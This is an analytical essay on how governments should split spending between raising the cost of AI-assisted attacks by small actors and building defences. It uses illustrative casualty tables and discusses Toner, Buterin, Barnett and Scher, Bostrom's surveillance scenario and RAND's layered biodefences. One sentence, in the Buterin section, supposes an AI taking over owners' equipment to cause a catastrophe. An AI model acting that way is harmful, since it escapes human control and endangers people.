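Some attacks have no good defence. Nothing available would protect a city from a nuclear explosion, so in Bostrom's story of an easily made nuclear bomb, preparedness could only help the survivors. Barriers and quick emergency care reduce deaths from guns and vehicles, but no city can put barriers on every street, so defensive investment reduces the harm in some places and leaves it much the same in others.

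Defenders also have to protect many places, while an attacker needs only one unprotected target. If 1,000 sites are equally attractive and a government protects 900, a competent attacker will go to one of the other 100, and the expected harm barely changes. Protection reduces harm more when the sites differ, because an attacker who can't reach a crowded stadium may have to settle for a less crowded target.

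Epidemics are an exception to this problem, since a virus has to keep passing from person to person. Suppose all transmission happens in shared buildings, each infected person would infect 1.5 others without filters, and filters in half the buildings cut transmission there by 80%. Total transmission would fall by 40%, to 0.9 infections per person, and the epidemic would shrink, which would also benefit people in the unfiltered buildings. Software falls between the two cases, because one fix to PHP can protect millions of websites, but only those whose owners install it.

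### Who pays

Defences are underfunded partly because their benefits are shared. Suppose a filter costs an employer $100 a year per worker and prevents $150 of losses from illness, of which the employer would bear only $60 and workers, their families and people they meet would bear the rest. Society gains from the filter, but the employer would lose money by buying it. Similarly, Murphy and Stone point out that companies are rarely liable for most of what a data breach costs their customers, so they spend too little on preventing one. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

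Awareness of a risk does not ensure prompt action. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They call for government, private and philanthropic funding for adaptation to AI, and compare it with climate policy, where about 27% of finance goes to adapting to climate change rather than preventing it. That share is not a target for AI, because the right split depends on how well each kind of measure works.

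Governments can use liability or minimum security standards to make companies bear more of the cost of their own neglect, or they can buy defences themselves. Esvelt thinks governments may be the only buyers able to afford protective equipment for whole populations. Defences with everyday uses are easier to fund. Cleaner air also prevents colds and influenza, for example, and prompt software updates stop ordinary criminals. A stockpile of respirators may sit unused for decades, so a finance ministry looking for savings could easily cut its funding.

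## Dividing effort between the two strategies

Governments have limited money, so they must decide how much to spend on raising the cost floor and how much on defence. The expected loss in a year is the number of attacks multiplied by the average harm from each. Raising the cost floor reduces the number of attacks, and defence reduces the average harm.

Expected loss is the expected number of attacks multiplied by the average harm per attack, so cutting either by a tenth cuts the loss by a tenth. The next dollar should go to whichever strategy would produce the larger percentage cut. If another $100 million could reduce the number of attacks by 4% or the harm per attack by 6%, it should go to defence, whether the expected loss is 2,000 deaths a year or 200,000. A government can therefore divide its budget without knowing the total risk, on which estimates differ widely, but it still needs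 some idea of the total to decide how big the budget should be.

### An illustrative example

This rule leaves out time, which can change the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks by small actors would kill an average of 25,000 people a year if governments did nothing more. A government can buy either of two measures for the same price. The first raises the cost floor. It halves the number of attacks immediately, but its effect then halves each year as technology advances. The second is defensive. It has no effect during the two years it takes to build, then cuts the harm from attacks by 30%.

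| Deaths averted | Cost floor | Defence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 12,500 | 0 | 12,500 |
| Year 2 | 6,250 | 0 | 6,250 |
| Year 3 | 3,130 | 7,500 | 9,690 |
| Year 4 | 1,560 | 7,500 | 8,590 |
| Year 5 | 780 | 7,500 | 8,050 |
| Total over five years | 24,200 | 22,500 | 45,100 |
| Total over ten years | 25,000 | 60,000 | 83,100 |

In year 3, for example, the higher floor leaves 87.5% of the attacks and defence leaves 70% of the harm from each, so about 61% of the loss remains (0.875 × 0.7). Over five years, the two measures together prevent about 1,600 fewer deaths than the sum of their separate totals, because both would prevent some of the same deaths. This overlap is small because the effect of the higher floor has mostly worn off by the time the defence is ready.

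These are averages, and what actually happens would probably look nothing like them. If the 25,000 came from a 0.5% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills five million, there would be a 97.5% chance of no epidemic in five years even if the government took neither measure. It could therefore spend the money badly, or not at all, and never find out that this was a mistake.

### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

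At five years, the floor measure leads defence by only about 1,700 deaths, and defence overtakes it about three months later. The table shows changes that would reverse the ranking at five or ten years.

| Changed assumption | Period | Cost floor | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 24,200 | 22,500 |
| Defence cuts harm by 33% instead of 30% | 5 years | 24,200 | 24,800 |
| Defence is ready after one year | 5 years | 24,200 | 30,000 |
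| The underlying risk grows by 20% a year | 5 years | 28,800 | 39,300 |
| None | 10 years | 25,000 | 60,000 |
| The floor measure loses only 10% of its effect a year | 10 years | 81,400 | 60,000 |
| Defence cuts harm by only 10% | 10 years | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Defence takes seven years to build | 10 years | 25,000 | 22,500 |

Over ten years, the floor measure does better than defence if it loses less than about 18% of its effect a year, or if defence cuts harm by less than about 12%. Real measures fall on both sides of these thresholds. Withholding a particular AI capability stops working once an open-weight model has the same capability, which currently takes about four months. Guarding highly enriched uranium has remained useful for decades.

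The example also assumes that the government pays for the floor measure only once. If it could pay every year to restore the measure's full effect, it would avert 62,500 deaths over five years. Yearly renewal is realistic for DNA screening, because suppliers can update their software, but nobody can take back an open-weight model after its release.

Defence also protects people from natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, which the example leaves out. If those killed 100,000 people a year on average (another invented figure), the same 30% cut would avert 30,000 of those deaths a year, four times as many as from attacks. Raising the floor can also prevent accidents through closer oversight of laboratories, but it slows legitimate research. For biological threats, the example therefore probably understates the relative value of defence.

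Delaying either measure does substantial harm. If the floor measure becomes less effective because the world's technology advances, rather than because the measure itself ages, adopting it a year late loses half its total benefit. Starting the defence a year late leads to 7,500 additional deaths.

### Nonproliferation

Much of the policy debate is about how quickly controls fade and whether defence can work at all. People who favour nonproliferation want to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The best-known statement of this view is *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. It proposes tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models.

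In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sets out the reasoning behind this strategy. AI that is good enough at coding and science could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new disease. Enough people would try, society isn't ready to stop them reliably, and even one success could kill thousands or millions. Toner thinks all of this is basically right, and rejects only the conclusion that governments must therefore deny people access to such models indefinitely.

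Nonproliferation has several advantages. It works before anyone attacks, so it is useful even against weapons with no good defence. It also needs the cooperation of only a few companies and governments, whereas defence may depend on every hospital and water company in a country. Nuclear weapons offer a precedent, since no terrorist group has acquired one.

But nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Governments could enforce it, at least to some extent, because bombs, unlike most technologies, need material that is hard to make. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they limit the training of the newest models much more than the running of older ones.

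Toner's main objection is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, as it did for GPT-4's level. By 2024, according to figures that Bernardi and colleagues collected, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A rule about the most advanced models can keep applying to a handful of companies, but a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to make a weapon, has to cover more people each year.

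She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin by monitoring enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Monitoring would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* reaches a similar view, because a system based on nuclear inspections can't keep track of models that run on local hardware. This is a strong argument against relying on nonproliferation forever, but a weaker one against using it for a year or two, or for a capability that only a few companies have.

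### Adaptation buffers

Toner instead proposes treating the diffusion lag as time to prepare. She calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period when governments know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't yet do it. Her examples of preparation include helping infrastructure companies rework their security, building new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack. For epidemics, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as sketches.

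She approves of companies keeping new models private for a while because that lengthens the buffer, and she thinks better forecasting lengthens it too. She also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation privately want a similar delay, of a year or two. If so, the disagreement is mostly about whether controls are a permanent solution or a way to gain time. This matters because a government that thinks its controls are permanent has little reason to prepare other defenses.

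The buffer may be too short. The lag is now about four months, and the defence in the example takes two years to build. To have it ready in time, a government would have to start 20 months before a frontier model showed the dangerous ability, so forecasting matters more than the lag itself.

Toner's own example is mildly encouraging about forecasting. OpenAI had warned that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. The Active Site trial later found that models from mid-2025 gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, so the warning seems to have come early enough to be useful. Governments have been slow to use the time, as with the American rules on DNA screening.

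She accepts that her strategy could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Infrastructure companies might be very hard to reform. She still thinks preparation is a better focus than restricting access. That seems right for most threats, though her argument is weaker where nobody has a good idea of what to prepare.

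### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes further in *d/acc* (short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration). He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers and don't concentrate power. He imagines an outbreak in 2042. Portable air testers get a software update to detect the virus, filters are already running in most buildings, and about 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. The epidemic dies out in two months without orders from any authority.

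His best argument is political. If attacking is easier than defending, people either suffer repeated catastrophes or accept a protector who then stays in charge. He also thinks central authorities are often dangerous themselves, and gives two examples from COVID-19. Governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. That cause is disputed, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Defences that people own themselves would still work if the authorities made a mistake.

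Buterin doubts that slowing technology down can work for long, because whoever cheats gets ahead, though he counts nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far. The criticism of his original essay that he found most compelling was that if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow the dangerous work.

In reply, he proposes making people legally liable for the harm that AI does, starting with users and possibly extending to companies that build AI or offer it as a service. He would also consider holding owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure the equipment.

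If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve them every week. So even a leading advocate of defence wants a way to restrict AI in an emergency. But this measure is meant for superintelligence and would do little about terrorists, because Buterin deliberately exempts consumer computers, and a small group or lone attacker could still run a modest downloaded model on one.

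Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defence because it would have to work in every important field and keep up as weapons improved. They expect some technologies, including biological weapons, to stay much easier to use than to defend against. If five kinds of catastrophic attack were possible and each defence independently had a 90% chance of being adequate, the chance that all five were adequate would be only 59% (0.9^5). Barnett and Scher suggest combining defence with strong controls on the supply chains for dangerous technologies, which they expect to require much more government involvement.

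This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but it is little help in deciding how to divide a budget. A defence that cuts harm by 30% is worth funding even if it would fail as a complete plan. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks. Their preferred alternative, an international halt to dangerous AI development, would not remove the risk posed by people who can attack without AI.

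*Biosecurity Strategy*, an article for the training organisation BlueDot Impact by Scharfman and Strahle (2026), identifies a more practical problem, which is that AI can improve an attacker's knowledge much faster than defenders can build filters, factories and stockpiles. Scharfman and Strahle nevertheless think the problem is very solvable, because the necessary measures exist and only lack people to carry them out. That is probably too optimistic about measures such as germicidal lamps, which are still expensive and unproven in everyday use.

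AI companies make their own case for acceleration. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Pachocki adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, and the benefit to defenders depends on how the models reach them. If an open-weight model matches each new one within months, faster training also gives attackers the same ability sooner, so defenders gain only if they use the months in between.

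### Preventive surveillance

Nonproliferation and defence both let some attackers through. Bostrom's thought experiment about an easily made nuclear bomb describes a world in which even a few attackers would be too many. He argued that stabilising such a world would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance. In one of his scenarios, which Buterin quotes with disapproval, everybody wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads encrypted video and audio for machines to interpret in real time.

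If thousands of people wanted to destroy cities and any of them could do it at home, controls on laboratories and companies would miss most of them. Only a system that watched what everyone was doing would have a chance, and it would have to be almost perfect. If 8,000 people tried, it would need to stop each one with about 99.991% reliability to have an even chance of stopping them all (0.99991^8,000 is about 0.5).

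It would also accuse many innocent people. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year would flag eight million of the world's eight billion people. That is 1,000 innocent people for each real attacker in Bostrom's world, and about three million in the present world, where Righetti's rates imply that fewer than three people a year seriously start work on an epidemic weapon.

The danger to liberty is greater still. The same recordings that can expose a bomb-maker can expose a journalist's source, a union organiser or anyone planning a protest, and a government would need little help to use them this way. People who feared this might stop criticising the government, and they would find it hard to vote out or overthrow one that could hear them organise. Barnett and Scher expect a similar trade-off if the US government centralised AI development and raced for control, with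 a low risk of misuse but a high risk that bad values or an authoritarian regime would become permanent.

They ask whether a milder system could protect privacy, perhaps with AI monitors whose memories are wiped after they check for danger. This would prevent some abuses, such as a clerk browsing through old recordings, but it would not stop a new government from changing what the monitors look for. They also mention a narrower option, which is to watch only a few critical points, such as DNA synthesis. That affects far fewer people, and an honest scientist who gives a name when buying DNA loses much less privacy than someone who wears a microphone at home.

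Universal surveillance is hard to justify on present evidence, because the weapon in Bostrom's story doesn't exist and narrower measures have not yet been fully tried against the weapons that do. His argument is better as a warning that people may end up with such surveillance if the weapon appears and they have prepared nothing else. Toner's shrinking-uranium example is a similar warning about nonproliferation, since a government determined to deny everyone a cheap and widespread capability would need something close to universal surveillance.

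### Matching strategies to threats and attackers

The right split depends on how good the available defences are and on whether the attackers can be deterred. Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by punishment, which means threatening attackers with consequences, and deterrence by denial, which means persuading them that the attack will fail.

| | Attackers who can be deterred | Attackers who cannot be deterred |
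|---|---|---|
| Strong defences, as against attacks on known software flaws | Defence, tracing and prosecution | Defence |
| Weak defences, as against a nuclear explosion | Controls on materials, tracing and retaliation | Controls on materials and information, with narrow surveillance |

Where defences are strong, they deserve most of the money. In the example, a defence that cut harm by 70% would avert 52,500 deaths over five years, more than twice as many as the floor measure would. Defences for well-run software may come close to a 70% cut. Where defences are weak, the floor measure averts more deaths even over ten years, and a government should accept considerable cost and inconvenience to keep renewing it.

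The row that epidemics belong in changes as defences improve. Better defences are possible, and today's are weak mostly because few buildings have good air filtration and few workers have good respirators. Making biological weapons harder to build therefore has extra value, because it protects people while engineers build the defences that would make it less necessary. This approach applies Toner's strategy to laboratories and suppliers as well as to AI models.

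Barnett and Scher point out that suicide terrorists are difficult to punish, so deterrence like that between nuclear powers doesn't apply to them. Denial may still influence some of them. If a visible defence also persuaded one attacker in ten to give up, it would cut the expected loss in the example by 37% (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) instead of 30%. It would then avert 27,750 deaths over five years, more than the floor measure.

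In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues that defences deter attackers only if people can see them work. She recommends responding quickly to outbreaks anywhere in the world, as with recent funding to speed up an Ebola vaccine for Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. She also thinks that terrorists will hesitate if they know that investigators can trace an engineered virus to its source. This argument is more convincing for groups that care about their reputation or survival. Tracing the anthrax letters of 2001 took about seven years, so attackers may not yet fear being traced.

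### Nine layered defences

In August 2026, Guerra's team at RAND proposed nine overlapping defences against AI-assisted biological attacks. Guerra made a shorter case for the same approach in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in September, and ScholarPeer reported the proposal in October. According to Owens, the nine measures aim to manage access to dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect misuse early and deter attackers.

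RAND argues for many layers because different measures stop different people, which also means that an attacker may not face all nine. If each measure independently stopped a fifth of the attackers who faced it, 13% would get past all nine (0.8^9), but 51% would get through if only three applied to them. Guerra recommends early warning and rapid response partly because some people need no commercial supplier and others need no help from AI.

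The RAND report also concentrates on preventing a release, so it is mainly a plan for lowering the number of attacks. A government that adopted all nine measures would still need to decide what to spend on reducing the harm from a release. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report on the merging of biology with AI and engineering, covers detection, attribution, response and resilience as well as prevention.

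Several of the nine measures would be less effective if the United States adopted them alone. Guerra writes that neither access controls nor early warning will work if they cover only half the globe, and that cooperation with China matters most. This applies more to access controls than to defence, because an open-weight model released in one country is available everywhere, while a filter in a Chicago school protects its pupils whatever China does. Cooperation is possible, since neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays on whether the two countries could work together on this, written by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that has met since 2019.

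The hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years to build. If the defence in the example took four years instead of two, it would avert 7,500 deaths in the first five years and would not overtake the floor measure until the eighth year. It would still avert 45,000 deaths over ten years, nearly twice the floor measure's total, but a government that judges measures by what they achieve before the next election would not choose it.
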